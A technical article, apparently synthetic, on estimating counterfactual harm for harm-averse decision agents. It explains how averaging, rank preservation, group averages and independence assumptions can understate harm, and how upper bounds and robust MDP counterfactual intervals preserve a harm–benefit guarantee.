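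Measuring harm requires keeping the noise the same in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The loan benchmark does this, but the tests on random graphs use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep the equations intact and change the noise to explain how the alternative could have come about. In the uncertainty test, the noise in the two worlds has a correlation of only 0.625. If an agent used these counterfactuals to compare an action with itself, it would find an expected harm of about 0.17 instead of zero.

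### A coupling that no dataset reveals

Stumpf and Quinzan also construct a family of models that agree on every observation and every experiment but have different couplings. With suitable numbers, two members of the family are

$$Y=0.5x+\sqrt{1+x^2}\,w_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y=0.5x+w_1+x\,w_2,$$

where $x$ is the action and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are independent standard normal noise terms. For any $x$, both models give $Y$ the same mean and variance. Let the default be $x=-1$ and the alternative $x=1$. In the first model, everyone gains exactly 1 from the alternative. In the second, a person gains $1+2w_2$, so the expected harm is about 0.40 and the expected benefit about 1.40.

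A network trained on an equal mixture of the two models should output the average, a harm of 0.20 and a benefit of 1.20, however many records the hospital supplies. A larger network or longer training would only bring the output closer to this average. The average gives a benefit-to-harm ratio of 6, so an agent with $\lambda=3$, which requires a ratio of 4, accepts the alternative. If the second model is correct, the true ratio is 3.5 and the harm–benefit guarantee fails.

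### Counterfactuals in a transformer's context

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can pick up a task from examples in their input. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether they can infer noise in this way. They trained small transformers of the GPT-2 type on sequences of numbers generated by

$$y=\beta x+u,$$

with a new slope $\beta$ for each sequence and new noise $u$ for each example. After up to 50 examples, the network receives the position of one of them and a new value of $x$. It has to predict what $y$ would have been for that example.

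Suppose the slope is 1.5 and the chosen example has $x=2$ and $y=7$. The noise is then 4, so with $x=4$ the outcome would have been 10. The network has to estimate the slope from all the examples, find the chosen one, and reuse its noise.

The transformers and three types of recurrent network all learned to do this with little error, though the transformers needed fewer examples. A transformer without attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions, did no better than always predicting the mean. A single-layer transformer with eight attention heads did no better with 50 examples than with one, but spreading the heads over four or eight layers gave much lower errors. The training data also had to be varied, with the equivalent of about ten different settings of the parameter behind the slopes and noise.

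Miller and colleagues got similar results for some nonlinear equations and for simulated populations of predators and prey. But with 250 numbers at each position instead of 5, the network did no better than predicting the mean. It may have been too small or trained too briefly.

Miller and colleagues' theory requires that the outcome and its cause determine the noise exactly, which fixes the coupling in advance. The theory therefore doesn't cover the hospital's treatments, because a yes-or-no outcome is consistent with several types of patient. Their main task is also a poor test of harm, because changing $x$ by a given amount shifts every outcome in a sequence equally, so everybody gains or everybody loses. They measured only squared error.

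### What a low mean squared error guarantees

None of these studies measured the expected loss that a harm-averse agent needs, although Bellot and Dhir came close with their counterfactual probability. The simulators that supplied counterfactual pairs could have been used to calculate the expected loss with little extra work, by subtracting one outcome from the other in each pair and averaging the losses.

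Mean squared error can be low even if a network misses every serious loss. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 200, who would otherwise have lived, and has no effect on the rest. A network that predicts no effect for anyone misses every death, but its mean squared error is 0.005, about half the graph network's error on the loan data after training on random models.

A low mean squared error does limit the error in expected harm. An error in the predicted counterfactual utility shifts the predicted loss by at most the same amount, so the error in expected harm is at most the average size of the utility errors. That average is at most the square root of the mean squared error. If the loan figures were errors in utility, the limit would be 0.008 for the network trained on the loan model and 0.10 for the one trained on random models. An agent with $\lambda=100$ would need a mean squared error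 of at most $10^{-8}$ to guarantee a score accurate to within 0.01.

The limit also holds only on average over cases like those in the test. As with simulation, searching for the plan with the lowest predicted harm tends to select plans whose harm is underestimated, but rerunning the network can't correct these errors because it gives the same output every time. If the agent knows the causal model, it can check the chosen plan by paired simulation. With only data, it can test the network's predictions for each action separately, but not the coupling.

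## Which shortcuts make harm look smaller than it is?

Besides training a network, designers avoid exact counterfactual inference by replacing outcomes with averages, matching people by rank, working with group averages, or treating the outcomes of two actions as independent. These shortcuts need little computation, but each one substitutes an assumption for the true coupling.

The direction of the error matters most for safety. An agent that overestimates harm turns down useful treatments, while one that underestimates harm can break the harm–benefit guarantee without detecting it. All of these shortcuts get the average outcome of each action right, so benefit minus harm stays correct. A shortcut that misses some harm therefore misses the same amount of benefit, which raises the ratio of benefit to harm. For example, if the true benefit is 0.4 and the true harm is 0.1, the ratio is 4. An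 agent that misses half the harm calculates a benefit of 0.35 and a harm of 0.05, a ratio of 7.

The errors below occur even with one plan, one step and unlimited data. Earlier sections described other ways to miss harm, such as choosing the plan with the luckiest samples, penalizing harm one step at a time, or treating the range from repeated runs as the full interval.

### Replacing outcomes with their averages

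Let $L$ be the utility a person loses under the action compared with the default, so $L$ is negative for someone who gains. Expected harm is $E[\max\{0,L\}]$. The shortcut calculates $\max\{0,E[L]\}$ instead, which lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. Because $\max\{0,L\}$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives $\max\{0,E[L]\} \le E[\max\{0,L\}]$. The shortcut never overstates harm, and it understates harm whenever some people lose and others gain.

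Suppose a person's loss $L$ is normal with mean −1 and variance 1. About 16% of people lose, and the expected harm is $\varphi(1)-(1-\Phi(1))=0.242-0.159=0.083$. The shortcut gives 0 because people gain on average.

Alice's investment is the same case on a larger scale. Multiplying it by 20 raises her expected return by \$1,900, with an expected benefit of about \$2,058 and an expected harm of about \$158. An assistant with $\lambda=100$ should make the safe \$10 trade instead. If it works with averages, it finds no harm and multiplies the investment by 20, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

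One shortcut predicts what another action would have done by adding the average difference between the actions to the observed outcome. Yang and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of this prediction equals the variance of the effect across individuals. The method assigns everyone the same gain, so any action that helps on average appears harmless, even if it hurts some people.

A more careful system predicts the average counterfactual outcome for people with the same record and subtracts the actual outcome. This is exact if the only outcomes are death and survival, because death can't be better than the default outcome and survival can't be worse. With graded outcomes, it can miss harm. Suppose a patient ends up with a utility of 0.5 and would have had 0 or 1 under the default, with equal probability. The harm is 0.25, but the average counterfactual utility is also 0.5, so the subtraction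 gives zero. A network avoids this error if its designer trains it to predict the patient's loss directly instead of the outcome.

### Assuming that everyone keeps their rank

Rank preservation is the assumption that a person has the same rank among outcomes under either action. For example, a patient who recovers faster than 70% of untreated patients would, if treated, recover faster than 70% of treated patients. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) express this in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* as a Kendall's rank correlation of 1, which means that any two people come in the same order under both actions. Under this assumption, finding a counterfactual takes very little computation. The agent finds a person's rank in one set of outcomes and looks up the outcome with that rank in the other, without knowing any equations.

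It also gives the smallest harm compatible with the outcome statistics, provided that utility is a single outcome of which more is always better. To see why, write $Y_0$ for the utility under the default and $Y_1$ for the utility under the action, and let $F_0$ and $F_1$ be their cumulative distributions. A person who falls from $Y_0$ to $Y_1$ crosses every level $t$ in between, so the expected loss is the sum of all the crossings:

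$$E[\max\{0,Y_0-Y_1\}]=\int P(Y_0>t,\;Y_1\le t)\,dt.$$

At each level $t$, the problem is the same as with death and survival. The share of people who would be above $t$ by default but at or below it under the action is at least $\max\{0,F_1(t)-F_0(t)\}$. If everyone keeps their rank, the share equals this minimum at every level, so the total across levels is as small as possible. Reversing the ranks, so that the best-off person under one action is the worst-off under the other, gives the largest possible share at every level.

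With two standard normal outcomes, harm is 0 if people keep their ranks, 0.56 if the outcomes are independent, and 0.80 if the ranks are reversed. If the two outcomes are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the harm is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi}$:

| Correlation between a person's two outcomes | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 1 (same rank) | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.56 |
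| −1 (reversed rank) | 0.80 |

Because of the square root, even a small departure from perfect correlation matters. At a correlation of 0.99, hardly anyone's rank changes much, but the harm is already a tenth of its value under independence. If the action also adds 1 to the average, a correlation of 0.5 gives the loss distribution from the previous example, with a harm of 0.083. Assuming that everyone keeps their rank gives a harm of 0, as averaging did.

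The aripiprazole study shows how much can depend on this choice. Richens and colleagues calculated the expected harm of 0.005 points at 19.3 mg using a model that combines noise that grows with the dose and residual noise that is the same at every dose. If the residual noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, treating it as independent from dose to dose would raise the expected harm to about 2.1 points, 400 times as much, and lower the ratio of benefit to harm from about 2,000 to 6. Full rank preservation would make the harm practically zero. The published model lies between these two assumptions but is much closer to rank preservation.

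The result applies to the size of the losses, not the number of people who lose. Suppose ten people have utilities of 1 to 10 under the default and 0 to 9 under the action. If they keep their ranks, all ten lose 1 unit. If the best-off person drops from 10 to 0 and the others stay the same, only one person loses. The expected harm is 1 in both cases, but the harm rate is 100% in the first and 10% in the second. An agent that penalises the harm rate can therefore overstate it by assuming rank preservation.

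The result can also reverse when a higher outcome is not always better. Suppose half of untreated patients have low blood pressure and half have normal, while half of treated patients have normal blood pressure and half have high. Low and high are equally bad. If patients keep their ranks, the drug moves everyone up one level and harms the half who would have been normal. If the ranks are reversed, the normal patients stay normal, the low ones become high, and the drug harms nobody.

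### Which models build rank preservation in

Many learned causal models assume slightly more than rank preservation. Wu and colleagues name three, by Lu and colleagues (2020), Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2023) and Xie and colleagues (2023). All three assume that a person's noise is the same under every action and that the outcome is a strictly monotonic function of that noise. Wu and colleagues' own method doesn't require the noise to be the same but still preserves ranks, so it gives the same minimal harm.

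Monotonicity fixes the ranks only if the outcome rises with the noise under both actions, or falls under both. In Yang and colleagues' example with outcomes $u$ and $-u$, both outcomes are strictly monotonic in the same noise, but the ranks are reversed. The ranks can also be reversed in the bijective models in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023), where each noise value corresponds to exactly one outcome. An agent can recover the noise in these models, but high noise may be good under one action and bad under the other. That paper therefore requires all models that fit the data to recover the same noise, up to an invertible change of scale. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) describes strict monotonicity as a choice of ordering, and rank preservation as a more general choice.

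The invertible networks described earlier normally preserve ranks by design when the outcome is a single number. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this to outcomes with many dimensions, such as images. It compares rank preservation to an assumption in epidemiology that rules out "defiers", people who respond in the opposite direction to everyone else. For a drug that helps on average, the defiers are the patients it harms. When outcomes have many dimensions, the direction of the error is less certain because utility may depend on the outcome in a complicated way.

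*Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) trains neural twin networks on categorical outcomes and constrains them to follow the designer's ordering of actions and outcomes. The paper proves that this constraint is equivalent to making the causal mechanism monotonic. If the outcome is death or survival and the designer ranks the drug above no treatment, the trained network can't represent a patient whom the drug kills. The earlier Gumbel-max models add random noise to the log-probability of each outcome and select the highest total. With two outcomes and the same noise used with and without the drug, they also rule out such a patient whenever the drug raises the survival rate.

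An ordinary line of code can build the assumption into a simulator. To decide whether a patient has a bad outcome, programmers usually draw a random number between 0 and 1 and check whether it is below the patient's risk. If the runs with and without treatment share a seed, they use the same number, so the treatment harms a patient only if the number falls between the two risks. In *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, Qi and Xiong (2026) study patients who pass through an intermediate health state before the final outcome. They prove that this threshold rule, combined with the most favourable matching of intermediate states, gives the lowest harm that the transition probabilities and risks allow.

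In the example, three intermediate states are equally likely under either treatment, and the risk of a bad outcome is one half in each. With a shared threshold, a patient fares the same in every state, so switching treatments harms nobody. If instead each patient would do badly in one or two of the three states, with all six patterns equally common, and the two treatments always lead to different states, switching harms a third of patients, although the predictions for each treatment are unchanged. Aligned random numbers stop a placebo from appearing harmful, but the way the program uses those numbers can still hide real harm.

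*Conservative Inference for Counterfactuals* (2023) deliberately uses the same-rank coupling, which it calls conservative because it gives the smallest treatment effect consistent with the outcome distributions. This is cautious for a scientist who wants to avoid exaggerating an effect, but it is the least cautious choice for an agent trying to avoid harm.

### Averages within groups

An agent can also divide people into groups by age, medical history or test results, and calculate harm from the average effect in each. This detects harm in any group that the action makes worse off on average. Jensen's inequality still applies inside each group, so the result is a lower bound on the true harm. Splitting the groups further can raise the bound but never lower it.

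For yes-or-no outcomes, Kallus derived both ends of the interval in *What's the Harm?*. Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the survival rates in a person's group under the default and under the action. The fraction negatively affected, which is the harm rate, satisfies

$$E[\max\{0,\mu_0-\mu_1\}]\;\le\;P(Y_0=1,Y_1=0)\;\le\;E[\min\{\mu_0,\,1-\mu_1\}],$$

where the averages run over groups. The lower end is the group-average shortcut. It also equals the harm under rank preservation within each group, since the two assumptions agree when there are only two outcomes. Both ends are sharp. The interval's width is the average of the smallest of $\mu_0$, $1-\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $1-\mu_1$, so it closes only if at least one action has a certain outcome in every group. The perfect allergy test in the first section worked because treatment 2 kills every allergic patient and no others.

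Suppose the hospital's allergy test comes back positive for 80% of allergic patients and 10% of the others. Of every 100 patients, 24 test positive, and 16 of those are allergic. Half of the 24 would survive without treatment, and a third would survive on treatment 2. The lower bound on harm is therefore $0.24\times(1/2-1/3)=0.04$.

| Information about the allergy | Lower bound on harm | Upper bound on harm |
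|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0.20 |
| Imperfect test | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Perfect test | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The true harm is 0.1 in every row. If a hospital with the imperfect test must treat everyone or nobody, the group averages give a benefit of 0.34 and a harm of 0.04. An agent that uses these averages accepts the drug at any $\lambda$ up to 7.5, but it should accept it only up to 3.

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that two well-chosen groups are enough to attain either end of the interval. For the lower end, one group contains everyone whose characteristics predict a negative average effect, and the other contains everyone else. The difficulty is predicting those effects accurately.

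In Kallus's simulation, the interval shrinks from between 0 and 0.5 to the single value 0.25 as people's characteristics become more predictive. He also reanalysed an experiment that measured whether unemployed people in France found work within six months after receiving standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling. Without personal characteristics, the lower bounds on harm were zero for a change from standard benefits to either kind of counselling, and for a change from private to public counselling. Including characteristics raised all three bounds, and their lower confidence limits, above zero. Some people must therefore have been worse off under each change, even though changing from private to public counselling slightly raised employment on average.

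A positive lower bound is good evidence that harm exists, which is how Kallus uses it. Used as a penalty, at any $\lambda$, it doesn't change the choices of an agent that knows each person's group and can always choose the default. The action with the highest expected utility in a group does at least as well as the default there, so its calculated harm is zero. Penalties can only lower the scores of the other actions, so the agent still chooses as if it ignored harm. With the imperfect test, it withholds treatment 2 from patients who test positive, as any agent maximising survival would. It calculates no harm among the 76 who test negative, although four of them are allergic and two of those four would have lived untreated.

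### Treating the two outcomes as independent

Independence means that a person's outcome under the default gives no information about their outcome under the action. Under this assumption, if a patient dies on a drug, the chance that they would have lived untreated is the survival rate of untreated patients. Richens and colleagues describe it as standard in clinical trials when researchers turn risks into statements about harm.

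Assuming independence can either understate or overstate harm, as Yang and colleagues also note. In Mueller and Pearl's example, where 49% of each sex survive with the drug and 21% without it, the assumption gives both sexes a harm of $0.21\times0.51=0.107$. The true harm is 0.21 for men and 0 for women, so the estimate is about half the true value for men and too high for women. For men, the estimated ratio of benefit to harm is 3.6 instead of 2.3, so an agent with $\lambda=2$ gives them a drug that it should withhold.

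Assuming that outcomes under the action and the default are independent understates harm if the action mainly hurts people who would otherwise have been fine. It overstates harm if people who would do well by default also tend to do well under the action. This is plausible for many treatments, because the sickest patients often have the worst prospects whatever the doctor does. The assumption gives the right answer when a side effect is equally likely in healthy and sick patients, as the allergy to treatment 2 is.

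### Treatment 2 at high harm aversion

When the hospital has run out of treatment 1, an agent with $\lambda$ above 3 should refuse treatment 2, because its benefit is only four times its harm. Survival is higher with treatment 2 than without it, so rank preservation implies that everyone who would live untreated would also live with treatment 2. An agent that assumes rank preservation therefore calculates a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and accepts treatment 2 at any $\lambda$.

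| Method | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 | Agent accepts treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True causal model | 0 | 0.1 | up to λ = 3 |
| Average outcomes | 0 | 0 | at any λ |
| Rank preservation | 0 | 0 | at any λ |
| Independence | 0.1 | 0.1 | up to λ = 3 |

At $\lambda=5$, the true score of treatment 2 is $0.8-0.5=0.3$, below the 0.5 for no treatment. Rank preservation scores it at 0.8, and raising $\lambda$ doesn't help because the agent multiplies it by an estimated harm of zero. Independence happens to give the right score for treatment 2, but an agent that relied on it would refuse the harmless treatment 1 above $\lambda=3$. If both treatments are available, all three shortcuts rate them equally, so the agent may choose treatment 2, which kills patients.

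Rank preservation must be defined carefully for outcomes like these because all survivors tie for the same rank. Wu and colleagues correct Kendall's correlation for ties, but with survival rates of 50% and 80%, even the corrected correlation can't exceed 0.5. The calculation above uses a weaker condition from *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026), which does apply here. It requires both outcomes to be non-decreasing functions of the same random number.

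### When do people keep their rank?

Sometimes rank preservation follows from how the action works. Multiplying Alice's investment by 20 multiplies every possible return by 20, so a market that is good for the original investment is also good for the larger one, and assuming rank preservation gives the correct harm. The assumption fails for treatment 2, where an allergy unrelated to the disease determines who dies.

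When outcomes are yes or no and the action helps on average, a trial alone can't distinguish these cases because, as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, it doesn't reveal which outcomes belong to the same person. Information about the participants can sometimes refute the assumption that everyone keeps their rank. Under that assumption, a change that raised employment overall would cause nobody to lose a job. Kallus's lower bounds on the share of people who do lose one are positive, so they contradict rank preservation across all the French job seekers. Wu and colleagues assume rank preservation only among people with the same characteristics, which these bounds don't contradict, though information about a further characteristic could.

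Researchers still use the assumption to make statements about individuals. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) examines the effects of requiring borrowers to repay in structured instalments. If rank invariance (another name for the assumption) holds, about 90% of borrowers gain on one outcome measure. Without that assumption, the data give only upper and lower limits on the share who gain.

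The derivations give the direction of each error, but its size depends on how a person's outcomes under different actions are related. To estimate the size, an agent needs evidence about the mechanism, or data on people for whom something close to both outcomes can be observed, such as the twin data that Danisman and colleagues used.

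## Which approximations keep a safety guarantee, and at what price?

An agent that can't compute harm exactly can still keep the harm–benefit guarantee, provided that its estimate of harm is never too low. To see why, let $\hat h(a)$ be any number at least as large as the expected harm $E[h\mid a,x]$, with $\hat h(\bar a)=0$ for the default, and suppose the agent maximises $E[U\mid a,x]-\lambda\hat h(a)$. The default then scores $E[U\mid\bar a,x]$. If the agent chooses another action $a$, that action must score at least as much, so

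$$E[U\mid a,x]-E[U\mid\bar a,x]\;\ge\;\lambda\,\hat h(a)\;\ge\;\lambda\,E[h\mid a,x].$$

The left-hand side is expected benefit minus expected harm, so the expected benefit is at least $1+\lambda$ times the expected harm. This holds no matter how the agent found the upper bound or how loose it is.

The proof needs the default to be available and to count as harmless. An agent that must choose between two bad drugs will take one of them whatever the ratio, even if it knows the exact harm. If a faulty estimate gives the default a harm of $c$, the benefit of the chosen action can fall short of the guarantee by $\lambda c$. For example, simulating untreated patients with separate random draws gave them a harm of 0.25 relative to themselves, which at $\lambda=2$ is a shortfall of up to 0.5. The designer can prevent this by setting the default's harm to zero. The agent also needs the correct difference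 in expected utility, or a lower bound on it.

Many approximations can err in either direction. If the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true harm, the same steps give

$$E[b\mid a,x]\;\ge\;(1+\lambda)\,E[h\mid a,x]-\lambda\varepsilon.$$

The last term can cancel the whole guarantee. With $\lambda=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, an action with an expected harm of 0.01 may get an estimate of zero. The agent then accepts it for any benefit above 0.01, when it should require more than 1.01, which exceeds the difference between death and survival. Adding $\varepsilon$ to the harm estimate of every action except the default restores the full guarantee, but it also lowers the score of each of those actions by at least 1, even if the action is harmless. The agent then refuses practically everything, so high harm aversion is only usable with very accurate harm estimates.

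### What a loose bound costs

If the bound exceeds the true harm of the best available action by $w$, the agent's choice falls short of that action's harm-penalised utility by at most $\lambda w$. This is because the bound lowers the best action's score by $\lambda w$ and never raises any action's score above its true harm-penalised utility.

An agent that knows only the survival rates of the two treatments can calculate an upper bound of 0.2 on the harm of each. If it uses this bound as its estimate of harm, both treatments score $0.8-0.2\lambda$, against 0.5 for no treatment. When $\lambda$ is below 1.5, the agent treats the patient, but because the scores are equal it may choose treatment 2, which harms some patients. When $\lambda$ is above 1.5, it refuses both treatments. Refusing treatment 1 prevents no harm and leads to 30 more deaths per 100 patients.

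The upper bound therefore keeps the harm–benefit guarantee but loses the other property of harm-penalised utility, that the agent never takes a strictly harmful action. Better information about one drug can even make the choice worse. Suppose the hospital must give everyone the same drug, and a perfect allergy test reveals that treatment 2 has a harm of exactly 0.1. The test does not change the bound on treatment 1, which stays at 0.2. Treatment 2 now scores higher at every positive $\lambda$, so the agent gives it to everyone as long as $\lambda$ is at most 3. The guarantee still holds, since the benefit of treatment 2 is four times its harm, but treatment 1 would have saved as many people and killed nobody.

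Tighter bounds on every action reduce both problems, but the bounds must contain the true interval. The range from repeated expectation-maximisation runs lies inside that interval, so its upper end is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

### Upper bounds for many-step plans

An upper bound can also make planning cheaper. The harm of a whole plan depends on the difference between two reward totals, which forces the agent to keep a running total. But a loss in the total can't exceed the sum of the losses at each step:

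$$\max\Bigl\{0,\sum_t(\bar r_t-r_t)\Bigr\}\;\le\;\sum_t\max\{0,\bar r_t-r_t\}.$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is still the reward from following the default since the beginning. An agent that penalises the right-hand side keeps the guarantee without having to track the running total. In the earlier example with 1,000 states and 50 steps, this reduces two billion combinations to a million pairs of states. The agent still receives the full penalty for removing the boiler's safety valve. But it is as overcautious about the operation that hurts this month and helps next month as an agent that penalises harm one step at a time.

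This bound still assumes a known coupling between the two histories. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) remove that assumption in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*. They assume the transition probabilities are known and ask what could have happened at one step of an observed history if the state or action had been different. The noise at that step must determine the next state for every state-action pair, so 10 states and 4 actions give $10^{40}$ possible noise values. Earlier methods searched over probability distributions on all these values, but Lally and colleagues proved that the search always has a closed-form solution.

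Let $p$ be the probability of the transition that occurred, and $q$ the ordinary probability of the counterfactual one. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

$$\max\Bigl\{0,\frac{p+q-1}{p}\Bigr\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min\Bigl\{1,\frac{q}{p}\Bigr\}.$$

For a patient who survived on one of the hospital's drugs, $p=0.8$, and the ordinary chance of dying untreated is $q=0.5$. The probability that the drug saved this patient is therefore between 0.375 and 0.625. For a patient who died on the drug, the formula gives the same range we found earlier, from 0 to 1.

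To choose actions, Lally and colleagues use pessimistic value iteration. The agent works backwards from the last step, and for each action it assumes the least favourable probabilities within the intervals:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\,\min_{\tilde P}\Bigl[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Bigr].$$

Suppose an action leads either to a state worth 0, with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, or to a state worth 10. In the worst case, the probability of reaching the state worth 0 is 0.6, so the action is worth 4 plus its immediate reward. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true value of the resulting policy is at least the computed value.

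Lally and colleagues use this method to find policies that would have improved on an observed history, so they bound reward instead of harm. An agent could adapt it to review its own actions. The agent would follow the default through the intervals, track the default's total reward, and look for the most favourable probabilities instead of the least favourable ones, to maximise the final loss. The result would be an upper limit on the harm its actions caused.

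### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Wide intervals compound over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. Counterfactual stability means that a different action would have led to a different outcome only if it raises that outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Counterfactual monotonicity means that observing an outcome never lowers its counterfactual probability, and never raises that of an outcome that could have occurred but didn't.

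Stability and monotonicity can each rule out the harm the agent is looking for, though both sound reasonable. For example, withholding treatment 2 multiplies the probability of death by 2.5 (from 0.2 to 0.5) and the probability of survival by 0.625 (from 0.8 to 0.5). Under stability, a patient who died on treatment 2 would therefore have died without it too, so the treatment harms nobody. With two outcomes, monotonicity is milder. It caps harm at the value for independent outcomes, which is too low for the men in Mueller and Pearl's example.

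| Assumption | Largest possible harm of treatment 2 | Largest possible harm to Mueller and Pearl's men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Monotonicity alone | 0.10 | 0.107 |
| Stability, with or without monotonicity | 0 | 0 |
| True harm | 0.10 | 0.21 |

If either assumption is false, the "upper bound" may be too low, and the harm–benefit guarantee fails. Lally and colleagues' guarantee that the policy will do at least as well as its computed worst case also fails. Their method lets the user drop either assumption, and in their tests this reduced precision only a little. Dropping both raised the average interval width from 0.138 to 0.140 in a model of sepsis treatment, and from 0.55 to 0.65 in the most uncertain task. An agent that needs a bound on harm should therefore not rely on either assumption unless it has evidence about the mechanism.

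The usual alternative is the Gumbel-max model, which adds random noise to each outcome's log-probability and so fixes a single coupling. It reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. For a counterfactual, the agent infers which noise fits the observed step and reuses it with the other action's probabilities. The model satisfies stability, which is why treatment 2 counts as harmless under it, but it can violate monotonicity. In a three-state example from Lally and colleagues, it raises the probability of reaching a state from 0.60 to 0.65, even though that state could have occurred in the observed step and didn't. The data alone are consistent with any value of this counterfactual probability from 0 to 1.

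Lally and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 observed histories for each of five tasks. The table gives the average total reward in the worst case over the causal models their intervals allow, and the time taken to build the counterfactual model.

| Task | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy | Time, robust | Time, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, less random | 346 | 304 | 0.26 s | 56.1 s |
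| Grid navigation, more random | −81 | −230 | 0.34 s | 54.5 s |
| Sepsis treatment | 1,660 | −85 | 688 s | 2,940 s |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 | 0.40 s | 100 s |
| Aircraft control | −99 | −221 | 7.0 s | 74.3 s |

The robust policy maximises worst-case reward, so it was certain to do better on that measure, and only the size of the gap is informative. Maximising the worst case can lower average reward. In the more random grid task, the Gumbel-max policy sometimes earned higher rewards and sometimes much lower ones, while the robust policy kept to the observed actions unless it could guarantee an improvement. For a sepsis patient whose treatment had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

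### When the probabilities are estimates

Transition probabilities usually come from limited data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each one with a confidence interval and derives counterfactual bounds that hold for every probability in the intervals and every compatible coupling. For example, when the two actions lead to entirely different sets of states, the upper bound is the highest plausible $q$ divided by the lowest plausible $p$. If the original intervals all contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the counterfactual intervals contain the true counterfactual probabilities with the same confidence.

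A treatment decision shows how much this extra caution restricts the agent. Suppose that in a trial, 80 of 100 patients given the drug survived, as did 50 of 100 untreated patients. With 95% confidence, the survival rate is at least 0.708 with the drug and at most 0.602 without it. The gain could be as small as 0.106 and the harm as large as 0.292, so the agent accepts the drug only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.36. With 10,000 patients in each group, the limit rises to about 1.36. No amount of data raises it above 1.5, because the remaining uncertainty is about the coupling.

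The same pattern appears in Lally and colleagues' grid-navigation test, where the true value of a policy was 333. The bounds on that value were 183 to 398 with 10,000 simulated histories, 241 to 389 with a million, and still 249 to 387 with the exact probabilities.

The test also involved finding the fewest action changes that would have guaranteed a better result. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated that number, so an investigator relying on it could conclude that one different decision would have prevented an accident when the data don't support this. The robust bounds took about 10 seconds to compute for the aircraft task, compared with 293 seconds for Gumbel-max.

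The confidence level holds only if the designer knows which transitions are possible and no hidden factor influences both the actions and the outcomes in the records. Lally and colleagues also set a minimum probability for every possible transition, usually 0.01. An accident rate of one in 10,000 would fall outside an interval that starts at 0.01, so the minimum must be lower than the probability of the rarest harm that matters.

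### Limiting the harm of decision support

When an AI system only advises the person making a decision, the natural default is that person deciding alone, which researchers can observe directly. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses this default to limit harm before deployment.

In this setting, an expert classifies something, such as an image, and must choose from a prediction set of labels selected by the system. A classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and the set contains the top label and every other label that scores at least $1-t$. At $t=0$ the expert has no choice, and at $t=1$ the expert can choose any label. The system causes harm when an expert who would have been right without the set gets the answer wrong with it.

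Richens and colleagues' definition compares what happened with the system to what the expert would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues reverse this, comparing what the expert did alone to what would have happened with the system. Averaged over all cases, both definitions give the same number, the share of cases in which the expert is right alone and wrong with the system, but the second requires only records of experts working alone.

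To calculate harm from those records, they assume that removing wrong options never turns a right answer into a wrong one. They call this counterfactual monotonicity, but it is unrelated to the assumption of the same name for decision processes. Under this assumption, the system harms an expert exactly when the expert answered correctly without it and the set leaves out the correct label.

The designer then chooses the threshold from $n$ calibration cases. Let $k(t)$ be the number of cases in which a set with threshold $t$ would have caused harm. The method picks the smallest $t$ for which

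$$\frac{k(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable harm rate. With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, at most four may involve harm. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is harmful. If new cases come from the same distribution, the expected harm rate is at most $\alpha$, averaged over possible calibration samples. Larger thresholds are also safe, because adding labels to a set can only reduce this kind of harm.

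Nobody can verify this assumption, because it compares what the same person would have done with two different sets. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker assumption that experiments can test, which is that removing wrong options never lowers the probability of a right answer. Under the weaker assumption, the harm lies between the figure above and that figure plus the share of cases in which the expert was wrong when working alone and the set contains the correct label.

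This upper limit can be too loose to use. In one of their settings, experts alone were right 77.1% of the time and the classifier's top label was right 84.6% of the time. The set always contains the top label, so in at least 7.5% of cases it contains the correct label when the expert alone was wrong. The upper limit therefore never falls below 7.5%, so no threshold could meet a 5% target. Even at $t=1$, where the system changes nothing, the upper limit on harm is 22.9%. Here too the designer has to set the default's harm to zero by hand.

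Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. For the first, they took 32,431 classifications of noisy images by 145 people working alone and removed those of the noisiest images. The second contained 194,407 classifications by 2,751 people who chose from prediction sets. The main results relied on the stronger, unverifiable assumption. The thresholds the method selected usually kept harm below the limit, but were often stricter than necessary. Every threshold below 1 caused some harm. With a limit of 1%, the method excluded the most accurate thresholds, so people using the system made more mistakes overall than they would have with those thresholds. All the images came from one benchmark, and they counted every mistake as equally bad.

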